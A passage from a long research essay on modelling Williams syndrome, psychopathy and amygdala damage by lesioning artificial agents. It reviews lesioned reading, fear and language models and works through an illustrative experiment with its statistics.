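The gene also affects myelin, the insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres, and *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* (2025) examines how. Deleting the gene from certain forebrain neurons makes mice more sociable and more anxious. Chen and colleagues describe two drugs that improve these mice's behaviour by acting on myelination. If poor insulation explains some of the human syndrome, the best simulated lesion might be to leave the agent's parts intact but make the connections between them slow or unreliable. Willfors and colleagues cite a scanning study that found weaker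 pathways between the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala in patients, which would fit this explanation.

*Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (So, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful animal result for choosing a lesion. Mice missing either half of the region froze about as much as normal mice when they watched another mouse receive electric shocks, and they groomed and touched a stressed companion about as much. One of those half-deletions, which includes *Gtf2i*, had made mice more sociable in earlier work. The paper suggests that people with the syndrome may seem more empathic because they are less inhibited with others, not because they feel others' distress more strongly.

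The groups were small, at 7 to 15 mice each, and the full deletion might have had an effect that neither half has alone. *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome* (2025) describes mice with a longer deletion, and researchers could repeat the test in them.

### Four candidate distortions

Since deleting a factor from Byrnes's formula only produces indifference, the experimenter has to hold a part at an unusual value, strengthen it, or remove something that normally holds the agent back. Four distortions seem worth trying:

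| Distortion | Strangers | Unfriendly people | Others' pain | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-enemy parameter held at "friend" | Treated as friends | Treated as friends | Distressing, whoever suffers | None |
| Oversensitive detector of people | Noticed and engaged more | Noticed more, but still enemies | More distressing in friends, more pleasing in enemies | Normal or stronger |
| Stronger reward for company | Approached | Approached unless the cost is too high | Unchanged | Unchanged |
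| Missing brake on approach | Approached | Approached | Feeling unchanged, but comfort offered more readily | Unchanged, unless the brake also restrained attacks |

The first two change parts of Byrnes's circuit. The other two need additions, a term for company and one for wariness of strangers.

Friendliness to strangers is the best-documented feature of the syndrome, but all four distortions predict it, so it can't help distinguish between them. Patients' willingness to approach untrustworthy faces is more informative. It fits three of the distortions but counts against the oversensitive detector, which should make a threatening person harder to ignore but no more appealing. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* reports that patients can still pick out a fearful face among neutral ones, so they don't simply overlook threat.

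The hurt-knee experiment tested how children respond to another person's pain. Holding the parameter at "friend" would explain why children with Williams syndrome gave extra comfort, since they would have treated an adult they hardly knew as a friend. A missing brake would also explain it, if typical children felt concern too but were too shy to act. Neither distortion predicts that children with Williams syndrome would give their own mothers extra comfort, because a mother is already a friend and approaching her takes no courage. An oversensitive detector does predict this, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with mothers.

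Spite has hardly been studied in people with the syndrome. The closest test is a game that Foti and colleagues gave to 14 patients and 17 typical children of the same mental age. The player saw candies set out for himself and a puppet, and could accept the division or pull a handle that left both with nothing. The player was always offered one candy, while the puppet was offered either one or four, so any extra refusals of the unequal division were a reaction to what the puppet would get.

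Players refused unequal divisions more often than equal ones, with no significant difference between the groups, although the researchers had expected the patients to let the puppet have its four candies. An agent whose parameter is stuck at "friend" should have been pleased for the puppet, so this is evidence against that distortion, but not strong evidence, because the main result pools both groups and the recipient was a puppet. Refusing an unfair share is also a mild form of spite. None of these studies tested whether people with Williams syndrome enjoy seeing an enemy hurt, which would be the most direct way to tell a fixed "friend" setting from a missing brake.

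Stronger reward for company and a missing brake are the hardest pair to separate. Suppose that

value of approaching = b + s − c

where b is the reward for company, s is the reward the agent expects from the other's feelings, and c is caution. For a stranger, let b = 0.3, s = 0.1 and c = 0.6, so the value is −0.2 and an intact agent stays away. Raising b to 0.8 or lowering c to 0.1 changes the value to 0.3 in both cases, and the agent walks over. With an old friend, c is already near zero. Only the agent with the higher b should work harder than before for the friend's company.

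*Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* offers some support for a stronger social reward. But feedback from a person can provide both approval and company, and only the value of approval could have increased. The evidence for a missing brake comes mainly from brain scans. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes a study that linked patients' amygdala responses to fearful faces with their tendency to approach strangers.

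The missing brake has the best support of the four distortions. It fits the findings on untrustworthy faces, the candy game and the mice, but doesn't obviously explain why people with the syndrome look at faces for so long. None of the four explains the phobias, so the agent would also need a higher gain on non-social threats. A general failure of self-control is unlikely to cause the anxiety, because Willfors and colleagues found substantial evidence that anxiety was unrelated to inhibition on a computer test. But that test measured how well people held back a key press, and the brain may restrain fear by other means.

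### How much is general learning difficulty?

A person with an IQ of 55 may trust the wrong people, misjudge what others think and struggle to keep friends even if their social drive is typical. Different comparison groups address different parts of this objection.

The untrustworthy-face study does not answer this question, because its controls matched the patients only in chronological age. Foti and colleagues compared their patients with typical six-year-olds of the same mental age, but the patients were 22 on average and had many more years of experience with people.

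Groups with other kinds of intellectual disability are often more useful for comparison. Willfors and colleagues note that adults with Williams syndrome have about four times these groups' risk of an anxiety disorder, so low IQ alone does not account for the anxiety. It may still contribute, since the patients with lower IQs were more anxious. In *Emotion Recognition as a Real Strength in Williams Syndrome*, Ibernon, Touchet and Pochon (2018) found that 15 people with the syndrome recognised emotions better than 15 people with Down syndrome at the same level of non-verbal ability. But *Autonomic responses to dynamic displays of facial expressions in adolescents and adults* (2009) describes emotion recognition in Williams syndrome as no better than in other developmental disabilities.

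The objection is strongest for the understanding of false beliefs. *Overview of Social Cognitive Dysfunctions in Rare Developmental Syndromes With Psychiatric Phenotype* reports that children with Williams syndrome, Prader-Willi syndrome (another genetic condition) and unspecified intellectual disability do about equally well on standard tests. *Theory of Mind in Williams Syndrome Assessed Using a Nonverbal Task* (Porter, Coltheart and Langdon, 2008) found a specific weakness compared with people of the same mental age, but only in a subgroup. An experimenter therefore has little reason to damage an agent's model of other minds separately.

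The amygdala findings are less likely to be explained by intellectual disability. Meyer-Lindenberg's patients had normal intelligence, which is unusual in the syndrome. *Amygdala response to faces parallels social behavior in Williams syndrome* (2009) compared 17 patients who were more typical of the syndrome with two control groups, one matched for age and one for developmental level. The patients' amygdalas responded less to faces than those of either control group.

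The matching impairment in an agent is a reduced capacity to learn anything, social or not. The experimenter could shrink the network or add noise to its memory until the fully trained agent does about as well on non-social tasks as an intact agent does early in training. Four agents would then correspond to four groups of people:

| | Full learning capacity | Reduced learning capacity |
|---|---|---|
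| **Social drives intact** | Typical adults | People with other intellectual disabilities |
| **Social drives distorted** | The few patients with normal IQ | Most people with Williams syndrome |

An intact agent stopped early in its training can represent the younger children. If an agent with reduced capacity and intact drives already approaches everyone, that behaviour is not evidence that the drives are distorted. Reducing capacity uniformly only approximates the syndrome, because people with it have much more trouble with spatial tasks than with language.

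### Abilities and agent tasks

| Ability or tendency | In Williams syndrome | Task for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching strangers | Heightened, even when they look untrustworthy | Approach or avoid unfamiliar agents, some with expressions that usually precede theft |
| Looking at faces | Heightened | Divide a narrow field of view between a partner's expression and food |
| Comforting someone in pain | Heightened, even compared with Down syndrome | Stop foraging to tend a hurt partner that makes no loud noise |
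| Fear of non-social threats | Heightened | Collect food beside a noisy machine |
| Amygdala response to threatening faces | Reduced | Record arousal when a partner looks angry or afraid |
| Racial stereotyping | Reduced; possibly not absent | Judge unfamiliar agents from a group that the agent seldom meets |
| Understanding false beliefs | Impaired, about as much as in other intellectual disabilities | Predict where a partner will look for food that has been moved |
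| Keeping friends | Impaired | Count how many partners return after repeated meetings |
| Spatial ability | Impaired | Find a route around barriers with no partner present |
| Recognising emotions | Disputed | Read a partner's hunger or fear from its expression |
| Picking out fearful faces | Spared | Find the one frightened agent in a calm group |
| Sharing without an example to follow | Like children of the same mental age | Divide six items of food with an absent partner |
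| Refusing an unfavourable division | Like children of the same mental age | Accept or destroy one item for itself and four for a partner |
| Gender stereotyping | Spared | Learn harmless differences between two familiar groups |

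## Damaged models that were compared with patients

No known study has measured how closely an agent with damaged social drives matches patients, but researchers have done this with damaged models of reading, fear, gambling and speech. The oldest example here, from 1991, is still one of the best because it proposed why the same patients make several kinds of mistake.

### A reading network and deep dyslexia

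People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read "river" aloud as "ocean". Nearly all patients who make such semantic errors also make visual errors, such as reading "while" as "white". They also make mixed errors, which are both semantic and visual, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt", and two patients made more of these than expected by chance. Theories that gave each reading ability its own component did not explain this combination well.

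Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice reproduced deep dyslexia by lesioning a small neural network. Guest describes this as one of the earliest uses of the technique. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) explains how the network worked and which of its features mattered.

The network learned the meanings of 40 short words. Its 28 letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs". Another 60 units exchanged signals with the meaning units, so the network could correct a rough initial pattern over several steps. Each word's meaning became an attractor, a stable pattern that draws in nearby patterns. Words that look alike start close together in this process, while those with similar meanings have attractors that are close together. Damage can therefore make the network settle into the wrong attractor, and the resulting word tends to resemble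 the right one in spelling, meaning or both.

After training, Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the connections, and tested all the words on ten versions of each lesion. They counted an output as a word if it was close to that word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's. They counted anything else as no response.

They also had to check whether the mixed errors were a coincidence. A random pair of the 40 words shares a letter with probability v = 0.36 and belongs to the same category, such as animals or foods, with probability s = 0.18. If visual and semantic errors came from separate faults, some visual errors would fall in the right category by luck, and some semantic errors would happen to share a letter. The expected number of mixed errors would be

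V × s / (1 − s) + S × v / (1 − v)

where V and S are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors. Twenty of each would bring about 16 mixed errors by coincidence. For every type of lesion but one, the network made more mixed errors than the formula predicts.

Damage near the letter units produced more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units produced more semantic ones. But with one exception, every type of lesion produced both kinds more often than chance. This matches the pattern of patients' errors, though not any one patient's scores. All 40 words were concrete, so the network could not show patients' difficulty with abstract words. Plaut and Shallice later varied the architecture, the training method and the vocabulary. They traced the symptoms to four properties, including attractors and richer meanings for concrete words, so the result did not depend on an arbitrary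 detail of the first network.

One of Hinton and Shallice's original results depended on the network's random starting weights. After damage to the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still got 75 per cent of food words right, compared with 34 per cent in the next best category. The same lesion had no such effect on a second copy trained from different starting weights, so the result was not a discovery about how the mind stores food. An experimenter who lesions only one trained agent could draw a similarly mistaken conclusion about, say, its kindness to one particular partner.

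*Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that healthy people made both visual and semantic errors when reading degraded words. An undamaged network with degraded input did the same. The error pattern therefore reflects how the system handles words and doesn't prove damage. Similarly, an intact agent with a blurred view of its partner may make the same mistakes as a lesioned agent with a clear view.

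### Fear and gambling

Researchers can compare a model with lesioned animals more exactly than with patients, because they choose where to damage the animal. When a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock, the sound can reach the amygdala directly from the auditory thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, or through the auditory cortex. In *Stimulus generalization of fear responses*, Armony, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (1997) lesioned the auditory cortex in rats and in a model that followed this anatomy, and measured how far the learned fear spread to other tones. The lesion did not change the spread in the model or in the rats, which suggests that the direct route is enough to distinguish tones at least crudely.

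This match is modest, because a model in which the cortex did nothing would also pass the test. But Armony's group had published the model in 1995, so they had less room to tailor it to the rats' results. In *The dual-route hypothesis*, Lowe, Humphries and Ziemke also rebuilt the model and examined how much its design choices mattered, including its division into modules.

A newer model, described in *A scalable spiking amygdala model that explains fear conditioning* (Duggins and Eliasmith, 2024), is better suited to comparison with the amygdala patients because it reproduces the separate nuclei of the amygdala and their connections. An experimenter could damage only the basolateral part, as in the South African women, or the whole structure, as in S.M.

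Wagar and Thagard's *Spiking Phineas Gage* (2004) presents a model of decision-making built from artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses. A part representing the nucleus accumbens combines information from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus with emotional reactions from the amygdala. Wagar and Thagard tested the model on a version of the Iowa gambling task, in which some decks of cards bring large wins but even larger losses over time. Healthy people learn to avoid these decks, while many patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage keep choosing them. The intact model chose like healthy people, but damaging its prefrontal part made it choose like the patients.

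But the comparison rests largely on a single preference, and anything that makes an agent overvalue immediate rewards could produce it. The equivalent for social drives would be to show that a lesioned agent stops helping, which many lesions can cause.

### Williams syndrome, autism and psychopathy

In 2003 Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith used their verb networks to study the past tense in Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome learn the past tense late and have trouble extending the "-ed" rule to invented verbs. The researchers altered the networks before training to match rival explanations of the syndrome, such as an unusual coding of word sounds or a weaker contribution from meaning. The work concerns grammar, so it doesn't help explain why people with the syndrome approach strangers.

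Idei and colleagues (2018) altered a humanoid robot that predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when a prediction fails. Sensory precision is the robot's estimate of how reliable its senses are, and it determines how strongly the robot reacts to prediction errors. When the researchers set the precision too low, the robot ignored its errors and never changed its intention. When they set it too high, the robot overreacted, and its intention fluctuated and then became fixed. Both changes made its behaviour rigid, which the researchers liken to resistance to change in autism. No autistic people did the robot's task, so the comparison rests on a description of autism. The study also shows that opposite faults can produce similar behaviour, and the researchers suggest that patients' inner experience and brain activity could distinguish them.

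*A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* (Prosser, Friston and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to the subject of social drives. It simulates a person who draws conclusions about himself by combining prior beliefs with evidence. He holds entrenched false beliefs about himself that protect him from shame and a sense of worthlessness, and as a result he lacks remorse and has an inflated self-image.

Prosser and colleagues cover only these two traits, which are listed as "lacks remorse" and "self-aggrandizing" in a widely used map of psychopathy. The map's 33 traits include "unempathic" and "uncaring" as separate entries, which the model does not address. The authors support their account with simulations and earlier research on the neurobiology of psychopathy.

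Prosser and colleagues' theory also implies a different lesion from any based on Byrnes's circuit. Byrnes expects people with sociopathy to have little or no wish for approval. Somebody who didn't care what others thought would presumably feel little shame and have no need to defend against it. To build the agent that Prosser and colleagues describe, a programmer would have to leave its sensitivity to shame intact and distort its beliefs about itself.

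### Language models and tests for aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. In Broca's aphasia, speech is effortful and ungrammatical but comprehension is fairly good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense. Since 2025, several teams have damaged language models and compared their output with patients' speech or scored it with clinical tests.

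In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OLMoE, a model whose 16 layers each contain 64 small sub-networks, or experts, and use eight of them at a time. They disabled one expert after another to find out which mattered most for grammar and which for meaning. Disabling the grammar experts made the output resemble Broca's aphasia, and disabling the meaning experts made it resemble Wernicke's. When they froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday conversation, the model recovered much of its language.

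In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored two models on the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, using only the items that work as text. A person who scores below 93.8 out of 100 counts as having aphasia. Scores fell steadily as the researchers damaged more of each model, up to 2 per cent of its units. Lesions aimed at units linked to aphasia did more harm than random lesions of the same size.

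These results are weaker than they first appear. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a drop of about one point was enough to put either model in the aphasic range. The test score measures overall severity, and in one of the two models the "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions had similar scores. The team also chose which units to damage by training the models on the speech of patients with each type of aphasia, so some resemblance to those patients was likely from the start.

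Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They made 2,528 lesions across five small models, each time setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one component to zero. Another language model then checked the output for symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery. It also checked 6,000 human texts, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

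| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

All the symptoms appeared in the models, but in very different proportions than in patients. In a smaller set of texts scored by speech therapists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model samples. Some of the models' repetition came from always choosing the most likely next word, which encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues searched for lesions whose effects resembled one type of aphasia more than another, they found some. But they conclude that the differences far outweigh the similarities, and that human symptoms probably reflect how the brain is organised rather than how language works in general.

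*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer match. The researchers gave the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which patients name 175 pictures, to a model that can process images. Each answer falls into one of seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning, or not a real word. They added noise to one of the model's 40 layers at a time, varying the strength of the noise and the number of units it affected. They made 50 random versions of each of 4,000 settings and compared the resulting 200,000 damaged models with 278 stroke patients.

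For 97.8 per cent of the patients, at least one damaged model matched the patient's scores in six or more of the seven categories, and for 79.5 per cent, at least one matched in all seven. A score counted as a match if it differed from the patient's by no more than people's own scores vary when they take the test twice.

However, Yang and colleagues searched all 200,000 damaged models for each patient's best match, and the seven counts always add up to 175, so they are not independent. To test how much luck could explain, they drew five settings at random, and one of them matched a given patient in six categories 34.9 per cent of the time. Artificial profiles with the same spread in each category but no connection between categories did so 25.8 per cent of the time. For matches in five categories, the real settings had no advantage. The damaged models combine errors somewhat as patients do,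 but a good part of the 97.8 per cent comes from the size of the search.

Yang and colleagues' model failed most clearly with patients whose main error is to say a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "buttercup" for a butterfly. These patients made this error on 38 per cent of the pictures on average, while the model made it on at most 8.4 per cent, even with damage to its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not organise its vocabulary by sound. Damage cannot produce an error that depends on a structure the intact system lacks, which is also why it cannot make an agent built on Blair's model spiteful.

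Yang and colleagues tested whether some lesion could match each patient on a one-word task, while Roll and colleagues tested whether lesions in general produce human-like mixtures of symptoms in longer texts. Their results look contradictory, but both can be true because the tests were different. Roll's test is harder, so a simulated social drive could easily pass a test like Yang's and still fail one like Roll's.

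### Fitting a model to patients

Researchers can also fit an undamaged learning model to patients' choices and see which of its settings differ from those fitted to healthy people's choices. Oba and colleagues did this with students who had psychopathic traits. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) did it with 28 patients with damage to this area, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people.

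The participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won points 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In some rounds the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they had no value. Each person made 48 choices in each of the three types of round. The rounds with worthless points show how well a person learns when no money is at stake, which helps to tell a social problem from a general learning problem.

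The patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage chose the better symbol only 57 per cent of the time when playing for the stranger, which was not reliably better than guessing. They did worse for the stranger than for nobody, which neither of the other groups did. They also lacked the usual advantage when playing for themselves. But their accuracy for the stranger did not differ significantly from that of the patients with damage elsewhere. The evidence therefore comes from comparing recipients, and a study that tested only learning for others could have missed it.

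Gueguen and colleagues then fitted 13 learning models. Most use the same kind of rule as Oba's model, with a learned value Q for each symbol and a learning speed α, except that every win counts the same. Another setting, the temperature β, determines how random the choices are. The best model in every group had six values of α, one for good news and one for bad news with each recipient, and a single β. When playing for the stranger, patients with prefrontal damage learned less from good news than when playing for nobody, and more from bad news than when playing for themselves. Damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small region within the larger area, was most closely tied to the changes in learning for others.

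If a weakened social drive made a person care less about the stranger's winnings, each win would count as ρ instead of 1. With values that start at zero, every Q would shrink by the same factor. Choices depend on Q/β, so this is the same as raising β to β/ρ for the stranger and leaving α unchanged. Gueguen and colleagues tried models with a separate β for each recipient, but these explained the choices less well. The patients' problem therefore looks more like a fault in learning than a simple loss of concern, at least among the 13 models compared.

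An experimenter could check this reasoning by taking an agent like the food-sharing one, lowering the weight on its partner's need, and giving it the symbol task. The fitted β for the partner should rise. If the fitted α falls instead, the method misclassifies caring less as learning slowly. In their supplement, Gueguen and Cutler (2025) describe a related check with 4,374 simulated learners whose settings they knew. The fitting procedure recovered those settings well, but none of the learners had a damaged drive.

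The two methods can fail in different ways. When researchers damage a model, they know the fault and observe the resulting behaviour, but sometimes no lesion reproduces the patients' behaviour, as with Yang's sound-alike errors. Fitting a model means estimating the fault from observed behaviour, which always produces a best estimate, even if every candidate model is wrong. Gueguen and colleagues therefore also confirmed that simulated choices from their winning model resembled the participants' real ones.

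### Practices that carry over to social drives

Some standard patient tests can be used with simulated agents. An agent can do the symbol task or a repeated trust game almost exactly as people do, and its results can be compared with published ones. Interviews and personality checklists don't transfer. The comparison is easier in aphasia research because both the models and the patients produce words. An agent in a small simulated world can only move, eat and hand things over, so the experimenter has to decide which actions count as comfort or cruelty, preferably before seeing how the damaged agent behaves.

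Scoring the pattern of errors carries over well from reading to social drives, where it matters more because so many lesions reduce helping. Suppose two agents each feed a hungry partner half as often as an intact agent. One has a weaker drive and skips partners that are far away. The other misreads expressions, so it ignores some hungry partners and feeds full ones. Their errors distinguish them even though their help rates are identical. Hinton and Shallice's formula could also be adapted to test whether two kinds of mistake, such as feeding the wrong partner and feeding at the wrong time, coincide more often than separate faults would cause.

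Matching individual patients is realistic only for some conditions. Yang and colleagues had 278 patients, and repeat tests from 156 people to show how much scores normally vary. Studies of psychopathy in prisons have included more than 100 men. But S.M. is a single patient, and the basolateral group has only about five women. For these patients, an experimenter can match broad contrasts between tasks but cannot say how close a score has to be to count as a match.

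Most of all, the aphasia studies lack predictions made in advance. Yang and colleagues chose each damaged model because it fitted a patient's answers, then used those same answers as evidence that the model matched the patient. They could have chosen each model using half of the pictures and tested it on the other half. An experimenter damaging a social drive could set the lesion's strength using the basolateral patients' investments in the trust game, then predict, without adjusting the lesion further, how steeply the agent's generosity should fall with social distance.

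## A worked experiment, from damaged circuit to score

The experiment below is an invented illustration, and so are its numbers. An agent has one item of food and a hungry friend. Eating the food is worth 0.5 to the agent. Passing it on makes the friend seem happier by 0.8, and the agent's reward for that follows the simplified formula for the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*:

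social reward = k × C × A × F × P

The factors are the drive's overall strength (k), the flag for thinking of another individual (C), arousal (A), whether the partner is a friend or enemy (F), and the change in the partner's apparent feeling (P). In the intact agent the first four equal 1, so passing is worth 0.8. This is more than eating is worth, so the agent passes.

### One choice, four lesions

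Halving A makes passing the food worth 0.4, so the agent eats it. Setting either C or P to zero makes passing worth nothing, and the agent also eats. Setting F to −1 makes passing worth −0.8, because the friend's pleasure is now unpleasant to the agent. This agent eats too, but it would find the friend's distress rewarding. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent shared its food could not tell the four lesions apart.

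If the food's value is lowered to 0.3, helping means giving up less, and the half-arousal agent passes the food on. The other three damaged agents still eat it. The experimenter can also vary the food's value and record the value at which each agent switches from passing to eating. This value equals the agent's social reward, which is 0.8 for the intact agent, 0.4 at half arousal, and zero for the agents with C or P at zero.

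Halving k gives the same 0.4 as halving A. An agent whose flag comes on in half of encounters also averages 0.4, but it passes food worth 0.5 about half the time, while the half-arousal agent never does. The experimenter therefore needs the individual choices as well as the averages.

"Halve arousal" is also too vague to describe a lesion. If arousal also amplifies non-social rewards, as Byrnes suspects, halving it throughout the agent cuts the value of eating from 0.5 to 0.25, and the agent keeps passing.

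### Telling C = 0 from P = 0

The product is zero whether C = 0 or P = 0, so no choice between food and a partner's feelings can show which factor is zero. The experimenter needs to measure an effect of one factor that does not depend on the other.

Byrnes's flag briefly withdraws attention from the agent's own body. Suppose the agent gets a slight stomach ache just as a partner comes into view. It should notice the ache late if the flag works, and on time with C at zero.

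A second test destroys the predictor that produces P. When the flag is off, this predictor's output counts as the agent's own feeling, so the damage should weaken the agent's reaction to the thought of its own pain, for example when it plans a route past a thorn bush. Setting C to zero should leave that reaction normal. Together, the two tests would give a double dissociation.

Both tests need an agent with a body and shifting attention, which an agent that only computes the formula lacks. The thorn test also works only if the experimenter destroys the predictor itself. Cutting the predictor's connection to the social circuit would set P to zero but leave the agent's reaction to its own pain intact.

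The table adds two lesions that could make an agent friendlier. One holds F at +1 for everybody, and the other holds A at 1 for everybody. The table also adds a stranger, for whom the intact agent has A = 0.5 and F = 0.5, and an enemy, for whom it has A = 1 and F = −1.

| Test | Intact | A halved | C = 0 | P = 0 | F held at −1 | F held at +1 | A held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food worth 0.5, hungry friend | Pass | Eat | Eat | Eat | Eat | Pass | Pass |
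| Food worth 0.3, hungry friend | Pass | Pass | Eat | Eat | Eat | Pass | Pass |
| Food worth 0.3, hungry stranger | Eat | Eat | Eat | Eat | Eat | Pass | Pass |
| Food worth 0.3, hungry enemy | Eat | Eat | Eat | Eat | Eat | Pass | Eat |
| Pay 0.3 to upset a friend by 0.8 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Notice an ache as a partner appears | Late | Late | On time | Late | Late | Late | Late |
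| React to the thought of own pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every column is now different. The two friendly lesions both give passing food to a stranger a value of 0.4, and they differ only in the value for the enemy.

### Comparing the columns with patients

The next table lists only the findings from the clinical profiles that are relevant to these tests. A dash means that the studies described earlier give no result.

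| Test | Psychopathy | S.M. | Basolateral group | Williams syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a friend | Little concern for victims | Warmth spared | – | Extra comfort for an adult in pain |
| Helping a stranger | – | Once gave her coat to one | Works as hard as for loved ones | Approaches strangers readily |
| Helping an enemy | – | Little distrust | Invests equally with a selfish partner | Approaches untrustworthy faces |
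| Upsetting a friend | Some enjoyment of callousness, in questionnaires | – | – | – |
| Noticing an ache late | – | – | – | – |
| Thought of own pain | Typical brain response | Little fear of visible threats | – | – |

For psychopathy, the candidates are halved arousal, C = 0 and P = 0. People with psychopathy respond typically when they imagine their own injury, which counts against destroying the predictor. Varying how much a helper must give up would distinguish the other two, but none of the psychopathy studies did this. The comparison therefore ends in a tie, though researchers could run this experiment with people.

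Neither column matches all the findings for the basolateral group. Holding A at 1 fits the women's equal effort for strangers and loved ones, but that agent does not feed an enemy, whereas the women invested about equally with the generous and the selfish partner. Holding F at +1 fits both of those findings but not the sharing task, where the women's generosity fell steeply with social distance.

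Holding F at +1 fits every finding listed for Williams syndrome, but the candy game is evidence against it. The formula has no term for caution, so the table has no column for the best-supported explanation, a failure to inhibit approach.

### Training runs as subjects

An agent that followed the formula exactly would give the same answers every time. A learning agent only approximates the formula's values, and two copies that start from different random numbers can end up behaving differently. Each simulated subject is therefore a whole training run with its own random seed, the number that fixes its starting point and later chance events.

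*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares each trained agent to an individual rat and the algorithm that produces it to a subspecies. A thousand choices by one trained agent are like a thousand trials with one rat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single random seed "an anecdote".

Even five seeds can be too few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same agent ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). If one group had received a lesion, researchers would probably have attributed the difference to it.

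Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, found that their margins of error narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they settled on ten. Ten runs may be enough to detect a large effect, but they can easily miss rare failures. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about one run in 20 went very badly, so a sample of ten had a 60 per cent chance of including none of these failures, and estimating the average accurately took about 30 runs. Rare failures matter here because an intact agent that never learned to share looks just like a lesioned one. Leaving such runs out of the intact group would exaggerate the effect of the lesion.

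The number of runs depends on the size of the difference. For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference Δ, the standard formula is

runs per group ≈ 16 × (σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation across runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for a set of language-model training experiments, in which a gain of 5 percentage points needed 16 runs per group and a gain of 2 points about a hundred. Variation between checkpoints of the same run is no substitute for σ.

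Pairing can reduce the number of agents needed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs all variants of an agent on the same 50 seeds and compares their scores seed by seed. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two lesions takes about 250 agents per group without pairing, but only about 50 pairs if paired scores correlate at 0.8. Pairing works best for damage after training, because the same agent can be tested before and after the damage. Agents that differ from the start soon have different experiences, even if they share a seed, so pairing them helps less.

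Simulation has one clear advantage over patient research here. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) relays the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza's argument that averaging patients' results makes sense only if all the patients have the same damage, which researchers can't assume in advance. An experimenter who makes the same cut in 50 agents knows the damage is the same, although the learned parts around the cut may still differ.

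### Did one ability fall more than another?

Switching points and walking distances have different units, so the experimenter converts each score into a standardised difference from the intact agents:

z = (lesioned score − intact average) / intact standard deviation

Suppose intact agents switch at 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a half-arousal agent switches at 0.42. Its z is −3.8. For food of its own, it accepts a detour of 11 steps. Intact agents accept 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so its z here is only −0.5.

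These values cannot be compared directly with patients' scores. Healthy people differ in their genes and histories, but the intact agents share every setting, so the agents' scores are unnaturally close together and any lesion looks severe. If the experimenter varied k and A across the intact agents, and the standard deviation of their scores rose to 0.25, the same lesion would score −1.5. Until the intact group varies realistically, it is safer to compare the order in which abilities suffer than the size of the drop.

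A common rule says that a patient shows a dissociation if one score is abnormal and another is normal. With a cut-off at −1.64, scores of −1.7 and −1.6 would count, though they are practically equal. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) reports simulations in which this rule very often found a dissociation in patients whose two deficits were the same size. The error rate was acceptable under a stricter rule from the psychologist John Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite, who also require the difference between the scores to be unusual among healthy people. Roughly, the experimenter computes

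(z₁ − z₂) / √(2 − 2r)

where r is the correlation between the two tests among intact agents. With r = 0.5, the half-arousal agent gets −3.3, which is very unusual, and the agent with −1.7 and −1.6 gets −0.1.

With few controls, the exact tests also have to allow for uncertainty in the averages. The software package *singcar* (2021) implements these tests and calculates their statistical power. Power is limited with only one patient, which is a problem for any comparison with S.M., but the experimenter can at least train more intact agents.

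Running many comparisons will produce some differences by chance. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* reports 56 tests for dissociations in individual patients, with the significance threshold lowered from 0.05 to 0.0009 to account for this. Comparing each of six lesions with the intact agent on seven tests makes 42 comparisons, so the same correction gives a threshold of about 0.0012.

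### Unequal difficulty

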